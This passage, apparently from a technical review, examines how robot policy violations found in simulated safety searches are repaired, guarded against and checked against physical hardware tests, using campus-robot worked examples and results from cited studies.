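A speed cap of 1.2 m/s works in all three conditions. It belongs in the motor controller, where the task policy can't override it and later retraining can't remove it. With the cap, the permitted 18 m route takes 15 seconds instead of 12. Triggering the stop at 1.5 m would also work in all three conditions, even at full speed, but the robot would halt more often for people who are only walking past.

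Force limits for a robot arm are harder to choose, because one arm handles many objects. In *OopsieVerse*, fragile objects take damage at lower loads than sturdy ones. A limit low enough for a wineglass might leave the arm too weak to open a stiff door, so the policy or a guard has to provide the protection that the limit can't.

### Correcting the reward changes other incentives

If an agent trained on the task reward alone finds the violation, the reward needs correcting. A route planner that uses the reward will act on the new values at once, but a learned policy won't change until someone retrains it. If the written constraint missed the hazard, the developers rewrite it and rescore their stored runs before retraining anything, because some runs they had classed as safe may violate the new constraint.

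Suppose they deduct 3 points each time the robot crosses the strip. At 1.5 m/s, crossing then returns 6.5 − 3 = 3.5 and the permitted route returns 4, so the robot stays off the strip. They then install the speed cap, which fixes the emergency stop. Under the cap, the permitted route returns only 10 − 15 × 0.5 = 2.5, while the 10.5 m crossing takes 8.75 seconds and returns 5.625 − 3 = 2.625. A robot retrained under the cap will therefore go back to crossing, because the 3-point deduction is no longer large enough to prevent it.

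### Fixed penalties and learned multipliers

*OopsieVerse* provides the clearest results for retraining with a fixed penalty. At each step, the reward is

r = task reward − w × damage

where the damage comes from the simulator's health scores and the developer chooses the weight w. A run counts as a safe completion if the robot finishes the task and every object's health stays above 95 out of 100. The experiment covered three tasks, with a different kind of training for each.

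| Task | What the training changed | Safe completion without the penalty | Safe completion with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve a cereal box | The random noise fed to an existing policy | 13% | 33% |
| Move a cup of water | The existing policy itself | 20% | 100% |
| Place a plate | A new policy, trained from scratch | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

The policy for the cereal box turns random noise into movements. During training, the policy stayed fixed and only the choice of noise was learned, so the robot was limited to movements the policy could already produce. That may explain why this task improved least, but the tasks also differ, so the table can't show which kind of training is best.

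A fixed penalty discourages damage but sets no limit on it. If the penalty is too low, the robot causes damage anyway, as it does on the strip after the speed cap. If the penalty is too high, the robot may stop attempting the task.

With a learned multiplier, as in the Lagrangian method, the developer chooses the permitted cost κ and the training finds the price λ. Liu and colleagues write the problem as

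min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies, of V_r − λ(V_c − κ)

where V_r is the expected return and V_c the expected cost. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ.

For the capped campus robot, let each crossing have a cost of 1, set κ to 0 and start λ at 3. Crossing returns 2.625, more than the permitted route's 2.5, so the robot crosses and λ rises, say by 0.1. At 3.1, crossing returns 2.525, so the robot crosses again and λ rises to 3.2. Crossing then returns 2.425, and the robot takes the permitted route without anyone having recalculated the penalty after the speed change.

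When κ = 0, the multiplier λ can never fall, because the cost is never negative, so a series of chance violations could push λ so high that the robot learns to stay in the depot. The multiplier also controls only the average cost under training conditions, and nothing adjusts it after training if the campus changes.

Many manipulation policies learn from human demonstrations and have no reward to correct, so developers can remove the harmful demonstrations instead. In *OopsieVerse*, a policy trained on all the countertop-wiping demonstrations finished the task in every run but did so safely in only 35%. Removing every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95 substantially raised safe completion across the five tasks tested. A less strict filter removes only the moments that lead to damage within the next eight steps. This keeps more data but misses mistakes that cause damage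 more than eight steps later.

### Training against an adversary

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and make the training conditions harder. Liu and colleagues did this in 2022, after showing that small distortions of the sensor readings could make apparently safe policies break their constraints. In each round of training, an adversary distorts the readings the policy acts on, a Lagrangian version of PPO updates the policy, and the adversary updates its estimates of which distortions will do the most harm. The maximum distortion grows gradually, because a strong adversary at the start could keep the policy from learning the task at all.

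The next table compares ordinary constrained training with training against an adversary that steers the policy towards higher task reward. It lists costs under attack by the same kind of adversary and rewards without any attack.

| Task | Cost under attack | Ordinary reward | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 184 → 0.04 | 561 → 498 | 11% |
| Drone, running | 79 → 6.6 | 346 → 226 | 35% |
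| Four-legged robot, running | 121 → 1.6 | 703 → 596 | 15% |
| Car, circling | 89 → 1.7 | 447 → 275 | 39% |
| Drone, circling | 20 → 2.4 | 707 → 358 | 49% |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 81 → 3.0 | 187 → 123 | 34% |

Training against the adversary was necessary for these gains. When the two car policies were trained with only random noise in their readings, they still had costs of 184 and 95 under attack. But the policies trained against the adversary earned between a tenth and a half less ordinary reward, which for a delivery robot could mean far fewer parcels a day. Liu and colleagues also warn that the training takes a lot of computation and might be unstable on complex problems.

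### Fine-tuning on the failures a search found

A less demanding approach is to train the finished policy a little more on the cases where it failed. Sagar and colleagues did this with a policy that had learned to lift objects from demonstrations. They collected extra data for the conditions that their reinforcement-learning agent ranked as most likely to cause failure, and accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8%. At least for this policy, choosing the right failures evidently mattered more than having many of them, since fine-tuning on all known failures reached only 85.5%, with 9.0 GB of data instead of 1.3 GB.

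Goel and colleagues fine-tuned two plug-insertion policies on the original plug and the deformed plugs their search had found. One policy worked from the positions of the objects and the other from a 3D scan.

| Policy | Success on deformed plugs | Success on the original plug |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, first shape | 25.0% → 87.8% | 96% → 87.5% |
| Positions, second shape | 45.0% → 93.8% | 96% → 96.0% |
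| 3D scan, five shapes | 31.3% → 81.3% | 86% → 87.3% |

They conclude that the policy keeps its original performance, which is true in two of the three rows. In the first row, the policy lost 8.5 points on the plug it would presumably encounter most often. Both studies repaired task failures, but a policy that inserts more plugs does not necessarily use less force.

*Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) describes a way to correct a trained policy that breaks safety rules. The method first searches for starting conditions that make the policy break a rule. It finds the first unsafe state in each failing run, then trains a helper policy from the states just before it, with a penalty for breaking the rule. It then adjusts the original policy towards the helper's actions in those states, using PPO's clipping to keep the changes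 small. For a simulated two-legged walker, training the helper took 2.8 million steps, and adjusting the original policy took another 20,000.

The table shows how many failures a search of 200 runs found. The figures for the original policies are averages over 20 searches.

| Task | Original policy | New policy, failures only | New policy, ordinary runs and failures | Refined original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
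| Balancing a pole on a cart | 174 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking on two legs | 41 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 41 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

For a fourth task, swinging up a pendulum, the paper's text reports no failures after refinement, but its table reports 89. The other three results favour small, local changes over retraining from scratch. However, the method needs a safety measure that varies smoothly over the run, and it can't handle rules about order, such as closing the jar before lifting it.

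### Guards that correct an action

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta considered letting the helper policy override the original one at dangerous moments. They decided against it because the combined behaviour might stray far from the tuned policy and earn less. A guard can avoid much of this problem by changing an action only as far as safety requires. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, describe the standard form of this correction:

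minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

Here μ is the action the policy proposes and a is the action the guard sends to the motors. The number c is the present value of some safety measurement, C is its limit, and the vector g describes how much each part of the action will change the measurement by the next step. A neural network learns g from recorded steps, which can come from random actions. If only one constraint is in danger of being broken, the answer is a short formula:

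λ = max(0, (g·μ + c − C) / (g·g)), a = μ − λg

Suppose the campus robot drives alongside the strip. The measurement is its sideways drift, which is now 0.8 m and must not exceed 1 m. The guard acts every half-second, and the policy proposes 1.2 m/s forward and 0.9 m/s sideways. Only sideways speed affects the drift, so g = (0, 0.5), and the proposed action would take the drift to 1.25 m. The formula gives λ = (0.45 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.25 = 1, and the corrected action is (1.2, 0.4). The robot keeps its forward speed and ends the step exactly at the limit.

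This guard predicts only one step ahead. That is enough if the robot can change its sideways speed almost at once, but a robot that needs a metre to stop would hit a person before the one-step prediction showed any danger. Dalal and colleagues leave a small margin before the true limit to allow for inertia. They also assume only one constraint matters at a time. If the robot is at the edge of the strip with a person directly in front, the formula corrects for one constraint and may not correct for the other.

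### Guards that predict harm

A learned detector can estimate danger for a robot that works from camera images, where it may be impossible to define a measurement such as sideways drift by hand. The guard in *RedVLA* is a small network that takes the internal activity of the model π0 as input at every step and outputs a risk score. It was trained on unsafe runs from the search, safe runs in scenes with a hazard, and safe runs in ordinary scenes. Without the safe runs in scenes with a hazard, the network could learn to raise an alarm whenever a knife is on the table.

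The guard halts the robot when the score passes a threshold. Developers can set the threshold with conformal prediction, by collecting the scores of runs that went well and choosing a level that only a small share of such runs would exceed. *RedVLA* used 5% for its guard.

| | Tasks used in training | Two tasks held out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, no guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
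| Runs with a violation, with guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Success lost in ordinary scenes | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

The guard prevented about two-thirds of the violations on familiar tasks and just over half on held-out tasks. Success on the held-out tasks fell by twice the 5% setting, which suggests that ordinary runs of those tasks got higher risk scores than the runs used to set the threshold.

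When hazards are rare, even a small loss in ordinary task completion adds up. Suppose a robot does 1,000 ordinary tasks and ten in which a hazard lies in its way. At the rates for familiar tasks, the guard would prevent about six violations and cause about 41 ordinary tasks to fail. That is worthwhile if the violations are knife injuries, but not if they are toppled cups.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied how such detectors perform when conditions change. They started from SAFE, an earlier detector that also reads a model's internal activity to predict whether the robot will fail its task, and added training and calibration runs with extra objects in view and reworded instructions. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. The added runs raised F1, averaged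 over a range of thresholds, from 0.71 to 0.75 for π0 in simulation. On a physical arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a rule that always predicts failure would have scored 0.73 because the robot failed so often. A detector that works well in simulation may therefore be of little use in a new room, even when its training data is varied.

A guard can also use the cost estimates of an adversary trained to cause violations, as in the work of Rahman and colleagues. Those estimates assume that the adversary takes over after the action, so they are probably pessimistic and may make the guard step in more often than necessary. The guard will also be unreliable in situations that the adversary never explored.

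### Going back instead of stopping

Stopping the robot prevents a collision but also ends the task, and an arm that stops while holding a full glass still has to put it down. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a guard that moves the robot back to an earlier position and lets the unchanged policy try again.

A risk predictor takes the last three sets of camera images and joint readings, along with the proposed action. It outputs the probability of a hazard to the robot's body, such as a collision or getting stuck, and the time until that hazard. It also outputs the same two numbers for hazards to objects, such as drops. About once a second, a second network chooses whether to carry on, save the current position as a safe waypoint, or roll back. To roll back, the guard picks the saved position with the lowest risk, plans a collision-free path to it, and then gets a new action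 from the policy. Because many vision-language-action models choose actions partly at random, the second attempt may go differently. Lou and colleagues first trained the deciding network to imitate simple hand-written thresholds, then trained it with PPO in simulation.

They tested the guard on 24 simulated tasks, with 16 runs of each. The results for π0 were:

| Method | Task success | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
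|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New action without moving back | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Rollback at fixed thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| SAFE, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE, then backtrack | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Asking for a new action on the spot more than halved the object hazards but did little for an arm already wedged against something. Rolling back first helped with both problems. Most of the improvement came from the rollback itself, since fixed thresholds did nearly as well as the trained network. SAFE was slightly better at preventing body hazards, but its risk scores often rose only after an object had fallen.

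Lou and colleagues also tried halting the robot whenever their own predictor detected a risk, and task success fell almost to zero. Nearly every run must therefore contain at least one alarm. This predictor suits a robot that can back up with little disruption to its task, but it would be a poor trigger for an emergency stop.

Some features of the test make the method look better than it is. Rollbacks do not count towards the limit on the policy's steps, so a robot with a deadline would probably complete fewer tasks. If the simulated arm couldn't move back along its path, the simulator could restore an earlier state, which no physical robot can do. The guard also can't undo a water spill, and a policy that always responds the same way to the same scene may repeat its mistake after every rollback. Deciding once a second is too slow for the campus robot, which travels 1.5 m in that time at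 its original top speed.

### Searching again after every repair

After a repair, engineers should first replay the stored violations. This takes little time and shows whether the known strategies still work. It cannot show that the robot is safe, because the repaired robot may have weaknesses that the old one lacked, or that the old search never reached because an easier violation earned more reward. Closing the 7-second crossing in simulation makes the 13-second one the best remaining unsafe route. The speed cap made it worthwhile again to take a crossing that the penalty had ruled out. Guards can also create new behaviour. For example, the simulated factory worker trained by Huck and colleagues learned to trigger the robot's safety stop repeatedly.

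The new search should run on the complete repaired robot, with the guard switched on and its delay included. It should also start from untrained agents and new random seeds, as it would after a test with a planted flaw.

A new search that finds nothing is evidence that the change worked only if the search would have found the old flaw. Suppose the first search found a blind spot with one seed in five. If the blind spot were still there, five new seeds would all miss it with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. The engineers would need 14 seeds to bring that probability below 5%.

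Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta searched again, running 200 new trials on each refined policy, and found no failures apart from the unclear pendulum result. In simulation, Goel and colleagues tested only the original plug and the deformed shapes they had trained on, so their simulated results show that those shapes are no longer a problem but don't show whether another deformed plug would be.

Repeating a long search after every small change may take too much computing time. Developers could make several repairs, replay the old violations after each repair, and run one full search at the end. If that search finds a new violation, they can undo the repairs one at a time to see which is responsible.

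### Signs that a repair has gone wrong

Lost task performance shows up in ordinary scenes without hazards, where developers focused on violations may forget to look. They should compare completion rates and times before and after the repair, since a robot can finish every delivery and still take a quarter longer, as the campus robot does under the speed cap. It also helps to count how often a guard intervenes when nothing is wrong. If the violation rate and the completion rate both fall, the robot may be committing fewer violations only because it is doing less.

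Forgetting means that the policy loses an ability it had before. It shows up in tests the policy used to pass. One fine-tuned policy, for example, fell from 96% to 87.5% on the original plug. The two-legged walker is a more extreme case, in which a new policy trained only on the failures had 145 violations in 200 runs, compared with about 41 for the original. That policy had never learned the ordinary behaviour, so it didn't strictly forget it, but a long fine-tuning run on failures alone could have the same result. Mixing ordinary runs into the training reduces the risk. Developers should also keep the violations from every earlier round and replay them all, because a later repair may bring back failures that an earlier one fixed.

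A policy or guard can overfit to the search, so that it does well on replayed violations but badly on new ones. Developers can check for this by keeping some of the discovered violations out of retraining, as *RedVLA* did with two whole tasks.

An even stricter final test uses a different kind of search from the one used in training. Liu and colleagues trained some policies against distortions chosen to raise cost and others against distortions chosen to raise reward, then tested each policy against both. On the drone's circling task, the policy trained against cost-raising distortions had an average cost of 0.9 under those distortions and 11.2 under the reward-raising ones. The policy trained against reward-raising distortions averaged 2.4 under those and 6.8 under the cost-raising ones. These averages vary widely between runs, but the car and the four-legged robot showed the same pattern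 on that task. Testing each policy only against the kind of distortion it had trained on would have made all of them look safer than they were.

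## How well simulated violations predict physical ones

All the searches and repairs described so far can take place in a simulator that models the robot inaccurately, and developers have to run the same tasks on hardware to measure the error. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, still lists evidence on whether safety carries over from simulation as a direction for future research. Existing comparisons suggest that a simulator can predict fairly well whether a robot will finish its task and which of several policies is best, but not how often the robot will break a safety rule.

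### Twelve matched conditions on a robot arm

Peng and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They built physical versions of two tasks from their household benchmark for a Franka robot arm. In one, the arm takes an object from a crowded table, and in the other it opens a drawer without knocking anything over. Three fine-tuned vision-language-action models attempted both tasks in the original scene and in altered scenes, where the target object had a new colour or the objects had moved. This gave twelve conditions, each with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs.

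Overall, the models completed the task in 131 of 360 simulated runs and 134 of 360 physical ones. But they broke a safety rule in 46 simulated runs and 123 physical ones, and they completed the task while breaking a rule in 4 simulated runs and 32 physical ones.

Peng and colleagues measured agreement with the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 if two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Across the twelve conditions, r was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for violations. With only twelve conditions, the true correlation for violations could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, but the one for task success is unlikely to be below 0.7.

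The table gives the number of violations in 30 runs, with the simulated count first and the physical count second.

| Task and scene | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded table, original | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Crowded table, altered | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Drawer, original | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Drawer, altered | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the altered scenes. In the original scenes, the models committed 27 violations in simulation and 33 on the physical arm, in 180 runs each. In the altered scenes, they committed 19 in simulation and 90 on the physical arm. The changes made violations rarer in simulation but almost three times as common on the physical arm. This is a problem for a violation search, because much of the search takes place in unusual scenes.

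Simulation and hardware ranked the three models in the same order by safe success in all four rows, though some of the gaps were only one or two runs. Simulation was much less useful for ranking them by violations. In the altered drawer scenes, GR00T N1.6 broke the rule most often in simulation and least often on the arm, while π0.5 did the opposite.

The crowded table is the most worrying case. No model broke a rule there in simulation, just as in the full benchmark, but the physical arm broke one in 57 of 180 runs. In the altered scenes, all 41 simulated successes were safe, while 28 of the 49 physical successes were unsafe.

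Some of this gap may come from the scoring. In simulation, the monitor applied fixed limits, such as a 45° tilt, but on hardware an operator judged each run and may have counted wobbles that the monitor would have ignored. Strict scoring can't explain the whole gap, because the operator recorded no violations in 60 runs by π0.5 and π0 in the original crowded-table scene, but 37 in 60 runs of the altered scenes. The physical scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately, so the objects may have ended up in more awkward places. Peng and colleagues describe the work as an initial study, not a calibrated prediction of real-world safety.

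The same kinds of unsafe behaviour occurred in simulation and on the physical arm. In both settings, for example, GR00T N1.6 sometimes knocked over an object before opening the drawer. Engineers can therefore use simulated violations to learn what to watch for on the real robot, even if the frequency of a violation in simulation is a poor guide to how often it will occur there.

### Predicting a rover's failures one at a time

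*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) compares individual tests instead of rates. The robot, a LeoRover, follows a taped track using a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. The researchers searched for noise patterns that would disturb the robot's steering while changing as few pixels as possible. Each pattern had at most ten small circles and covered less than 10% of the image.

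Researchers tried 600 patterns in simulation and picked 60 to test on the physical rover. Half of the 60 had driven the simulated rover off its track. Each of the 60 ran once on the physical rover and twice in the simulator, whose results vary from run to run. Each simulator run was compared with the physical run of the same pattern, for a total of 120 comparisons.

| | Physical rover left the track | Physical rover stayed on |
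|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulated one failed, a precision of 0.95. The simulator predicted 58 of the 86 physical failures, a recall of 0.67. In the 59 comparisons where the simulated rover stayed on the track, the real one still left it 28 times, or 47%.

The precision is less impressive given how often the rover failed. It left the track with 43 of the 60 patterns, so always predicting failure would have been correct 72% of the time. The simulator's predictions were correct in 89 of 120 comparisons, or 74%. They still helped distinguish between patterns, because the physical rover failed in 95% of the comparisons where the simulated one failed and in 47% of those where the simulated one succeeded.

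Recall depends on which patterns the testers choose. Suppose Sohail and colleagues had picked nine patterns that looked harmless in simulation for every one that failed there. If 47% of the harmless-looking patterns still caused physical failures, recall would have been only about 0.18. Developers therefore can't assume that their own simulator will catch two-thirds of the failures.

However, differences in physics may not explain all 28 misses. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left an unsteady rover less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose different layouts to test whether their method worked on more than one. They also defined failure differently in the two settings. The simulator measured how far the rover's centre was from the middle of the track, but the physical rover failed only when both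 front wheels had crossed the line and its camera could no longer see the line. They suggest friction, lighting, sensor noise and other factors as possible reasons for the misses, but did not test any of them.

Despite the different tracks, simulation partly predicted severity. Among the patterns that caused failures in both settings, those that caused them sooner in simulation also tended to cause them sooner on the physical rover, with a correlation of 0.62.

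### Whether hazards and repairs carry over

The hardware trials in *RedVLA* checked only whether the dangers found in simulation also exist outside it. In ordinary scenes, the models π0 and π0.5 succeeded more than 90% of the time at using Franka arms to place a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl. The testers then laid a knife on the target object and stood cups along the arm's path. They ran each task ten times, and in over 80% of runs the arm grasped the knife or knocked over cups. These results are good evidence that the models don't avoid such hazards, but they can't show which dangers simulation misses, because the testers put the hazards where they expected trouble.

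Researchers can also use hardware to test whether a repair made in simulation still works. *OopsieVerse* compared two policies, both trained on simulated demonstrations, at shelving a cereal box and pouring water. One policy learned from demonstrations by people who could not see how much damage they were doing, and the other from a set without the damaging demonstrations. Each policy had 20 physical trials, ten per task.

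| | Damage ignored | Damaging demonstrations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 70% | 75% |
| Task completed safely | 5% | 65% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 75% | 15% |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 runs to 3, which is unlikely to be due to chance even with so few trials. But both policies received the objects' positions directly instead of camera images, so the experiment did not test the effect of differences between simulated and real images.

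Lou and colleagues tested their rollback guard on a physical robot that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs of each task. The guard reduced hazards by about 78% on average without lowering task success, similar to the reduction of about three-quarters for π0 in simulation. The network that decides when to roll back worked on the real robot unchanged, but the risk predictor first needed more training on labelled real-world images. The result therefore supports the decision network more than the risk predictor.

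Safety training that looks harmless in simulation can also make a physical robot less safe. Abbas and colleagues tested a safety-trained policy and an ordinary one both in simulation and on a physical arm. In simulation, each policy broke the joint speed limit an average of 0.018 times per run. On the physical arm, the ordinary policy broke it 0.2 times per run and the safety-trained one 1.05 times. With an obstacle in the way, the rates were again almost equal in simulation, but on the physical arm they were 0.26 for the ordinary policy and 2.05 for the safety-trained one. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the physics engine caused the mismatch between simulation and the physical arm.

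Their collision figures show that the safety-trained arm did worse than the ordinary one both in simulation and on hardware when collisions with the cube it was trying to grasp are counted. It collided 0.057 times per run in simulation, compared with 0.050 for the ordinary arm, and 0.4 times on hardware, compared with 0.2. The simulation results list cube collisions separately, and without them the simulated figures are 0.043 for the safety-trained arm and 0.048 for the ordinary one, so the ranking seems to reverse on hardware here too. The simulated figures also average tests from all stages of training, while the physical ones come from about 20 runs of the finished policy.

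Most of these studies measured violations differently in simulation and in physical tests. In the physical tests, Peng and colleagues replaced the monitor with an operator's judgement, and *OopsieVerse* replaced the health score with visible damage. Developers can remove part of the problem by attaching tracking markers to the physical objects. The same program could then check tilt and height in both settings, and any remaining disagreement would have to come from the robot, the scene or the physics. Contact forces are harder to compare because a force sensor in the wrist doesn't measure a collision at the elbow.

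### Why the two disagree

Some disagreements arise because the simulator models a quantity but gives it the wrong value. Developers can measure that quantity and then randomise it by drawing a new value from a realistic range for each simulated run. Others arise because the simulator does not model the real cause at all, so changing its values cannot help.

| Cause | Can developers measure it? | Can they vary it in simulation? |
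|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Friction yes, contact forces partly | Yes, but only within the engine's contact model |
| Sensor noise and delay | Mostly, from logs | Yes |
| Wear | Yes, but it keeps changing | Yes, if they know how far it can go |
| Soft materials | With difficulty | Only if the simulator includes them |
| Damage | Partly, by breaking samples | Thresholds yes, after-effects often no |
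| Human behaviour | Walking yes, habits around the robot only later | Movements yes, but their likelihood is a guess |

**Contact and friction.** The campus robot, now capped at 1.2 m/s, triggers its emergency stop 1 m from a person and takes 0.2 seconds to react. If it then brakes at b m/s², it needs

1.2 × 0.2 + 1.2² / (2b) metres

to stop. This is less than 1 m as long as b is above about 0.95. The developers had considered values down to 1.0, for a heavily loaded robot. If wet leaves reduce the braking to 0.8, the robot needs 1.14 m and hits the person at almost 0.5 m/s. A search that varied b between 1.0 and 1.5 could never find this collision, however long it ran, so the developers need to measure braking on the worst surfaces along the route.

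Physics engines differ in how they calculate contacts, so a simulated robot arm can move differently from the real one even when the friction coefficient is accurate. Randomising friction won't correct an engine that puts a contact point in the wrong place.

**Sensor noise and delay.** Developers can record the campus robot's reaction time, but the average can mislead them. With normal braking, the capped robot stops in time if it reacts within 0.43 seconds. Suppose it usually reacts in 0.2 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5 when its processor is busy. A simulation that varies the delay between 0.15 and 0.25 seconds would show no collisions, because it leaves out the 0.5-second delays that could cause them. Drawing delays from the robot's logs, including the longest ones, would be better.

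Camera images are harder to reproduce because glare, shadows and dirt on the lens can't be described by a single number. Lou and colleagues had to train their predictor on real images, which suggests that appearance accounts for a good part of the gap for robots that rely on cameras, but they did not isolate its effect.

Tyres, brakes, gripper pads and batteries wear with use, so a simulator that matches a new robot will match it less well a year later. Physical tests can leave out these changes too. Sohail and colleagues recharged the rover whenever its battery fell below 12 volts, then required two clean laps before continuing. This was sensible because the effects of a weak battery could have been mistaken for those of the noise, but the tests therefore provide little evidence about a rover with a weak battery. Developers can simulate parts at the end of their service life and repeat the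 measurements whenever they do maintenance.

Many simulations model a pedestrian as a rigid shape and leave out soft materials such as a loose coat or a dog's lead. A real lead lying across the path could catch in a robot's wheel and pull someone over. Changing the friction or the pedestrian's weight can't produce this accident in a simulation that has no lead. Developers can add a lead once they have thought of it, but they then have to decide how it stretches, slides and tangles.

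The health score in *OopsieVerse* records damage without changing how the object behaves. A glass whose health has fallen to 0 can still hold water, whereas a real one might leak over a laptop or leave splinters on the floor. The simulation can therefore detect the break but miss the leak or splinters that might follow. Physical tests have the opposite weakness, because an observer will notice the splinters but may miss a hairline crack.

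**Human behaviour.** None of the physical comparisons above placed a person near the robot. Before deployment, developers can film the campus and measure how fast people walk and how often they stop, but those people aren't reacting to a delivery robot. After a month, regular passers-by may walk closer because they trust it to stop, and children may jump in front of it for fun. A simulation can include these movements, but nobody can know how common they will be until the robot is in use.

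Kim and colleagues point out that in long manipulation tasks, early mistakes can build up unnoticed and cause harm only at a later contact. An arm that grips a jar 1 cm too high may carry it safely across the table and then tip it on the edge of a shelf. A simulated run that ends after the grasp wouldn't reveal the problem. If a long physical run differs from its simulation, comparing the two stage by stage can show where they first diverge.

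### Forecasting failures from edited images

An alternative is to start from real camera images, so that the simulator doesn't have to reproduce the robot's surroundings. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) aim to predict which conditions will make a robot policy fail, without running it in them. Their system, RoboART, takes images from ordinary runs and uses a generative image editor to change the surroundings, such as the lighting or background objects. A detector tuned to the policy then measures how unusual the edited images are, and RoboART converts that measurement into a predicted success rate.

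Majumdar and colleagues compared the predictions with more than 500 physical trials in twelve unusual conditions. On average, the predicted and actual success rates differed by less than 0.19. With an error of 0.19, a policy predicted to succeed 60% of the time could actually succeed 41% or 79% of the time. That is too imprecise for deciding whether to deploy a policy, but good enough for choosing which conditions to test first. When the researchers collected more training data in the conditions predicted to be difficult, performance rose to between two and seven times its previous level.

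However, RoboART predicts task success, not safety violations. In strange lighting, one policy might freeze and another might sweep a glass off the table, and both would count as failures. The results of Peng and colleagues show that an accurate forecast of success can badly mislead developers about safety. Edited images might still have helped in their study, since an image editor can make changes such as giving the target object a new colour.

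Developers could combine the two approaches by using edited images to find conditions that cause the policy to make errors, then running those conditions in a physics simulator to see whether the errors lead to a violation. They would still need to test the physical robot, but they would have a better idea of which conditions to test first.

### Video models as simulators

A learned video model can replace the physics engine entirely. It takes recent camera frames and the robot's next movements and generates the frames that should follow. The policy treats these frames as input from its own cameras and chooses new movements, which go back into the model to generate more frames. Google DeepMind has tested the safety of its Gemini Robotics policies this way, using a version of its video model Veo.

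Such a model learns from recordings of real scenes, so nobody has to write equations for cloth, liquids or reflections. Testers can add a hazard by editing the first frame, without building a three-dimensional model of the hazard. The model could help reduce disagreement between simulated and physical results caused by soft materials and the appearance of the scene, both of which physics engines handle badly.

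Video makes a violation search harder, though. The safety monitor needs positions and contact forces, but a video contains only pixels, so a person or another model has to determine whether the robot broke a rule. Some violations also aren't visible in the video. An arm that presses on a plate with 60 N can look the same as one that presses with 20 N unless the plate breaks.

The model may also be least accurate at predicting accidents, which matter most here, because recordings of robots usually contain few of them. When a full glass should tip over, the model might instead show it wobbling and settling, or passing through the gripper. Small mistakes can also add up because each new frame depends on earlier generated ones. A violation-seeking agent would probably learn to exploit these errors, as the agent trained in an imitation of Doom did.

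Before relying on a video model for safety, developers should compare it with matched physical runs, as Peng and colleagues did with their physics engine. They should count violations separately from successes, because ranking policies correctly by success would not show that the model predicts violations correctly.

### How much a simulated result should count

The rover results make it possible to estimate how far a simulated result should change an engineer's mind. The simulator predicted failure in 67% of the comparisons where the physical rover failed, and in 9% of those where it didn't. If a share p of all conditions are physically unsafe, the probability that a simulated failure is real is

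0.67p / (0.67p + 0.09(1 − p))

The table gives the results of this formula, and of the matching one for a simulated success, for different values of p. The results are calculated from the experiment's unrounded rates.

| Share of conditions that are unsafe | Chance of physical failure after a simulated failure | Chance of physical failure after a simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| 72%, as in the rover test | 95% | 47% |
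| 10% | 46% | 4% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.4% |

If only 1% of conditions are unsafe, most simulated failures are false alarms. But a condition that fails in simulation is still about seven times as likely to be unsafe as one picked at random, so it is worth investigating. The calculation assumes that the simulator's error rates stay the same. This is optimistic for a trained agent, which may have learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics.

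At most, a simulated success reduces the estimated chance of failure to about a third of what it was before. This helps if the danger was already small, but it can't show that a risky condition is safe. The reduction also applies only to dangers the simulator can represent. A simulation without dog leads will produce no accidents involving them, even if such accidents are common in reality, so developers can't learn anything about that risk from the results.

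The crowded table comes close to this extreme. The simulator reported no violations in either the original or the altered scenes, but the physical arm committed 4 in 90 runs of the original scenes and 53 in 90 runs of the altered ones. Nobody could have used the simulated violations to tell the two sets of scenes apart.

Developers therefore need to spend some of their hardware time on conditions that looked safe in simulation. Sohail and colleagues devoted half of their physical runs to such conditions. If they had tested only the patterns that failed in simulation, they would have found excellent precision but could not have estimated recall. If developers have time for only a few of these checks, it makes sense to choose conditions where the simulator is most likely to be inaccurate, such as a worn robot, a soft object or a scene that differs from those used to tune the simulator.

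## Deciding whether the robot is ready for physical use

Whether the campus robot is safe enough to drive among people depends partly on how often it will hurt someone. A violation search can show that an accident is possible, at least in the simulator, but not how often it will happen, because the agent causes it on purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, the trained simulated worker hit the factory robot more often than one that moved at random in most set-ups. Real workers try to stay out of the way, so neither collision count can be used as an accident rate.

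### Bounding the failure rate with random runs

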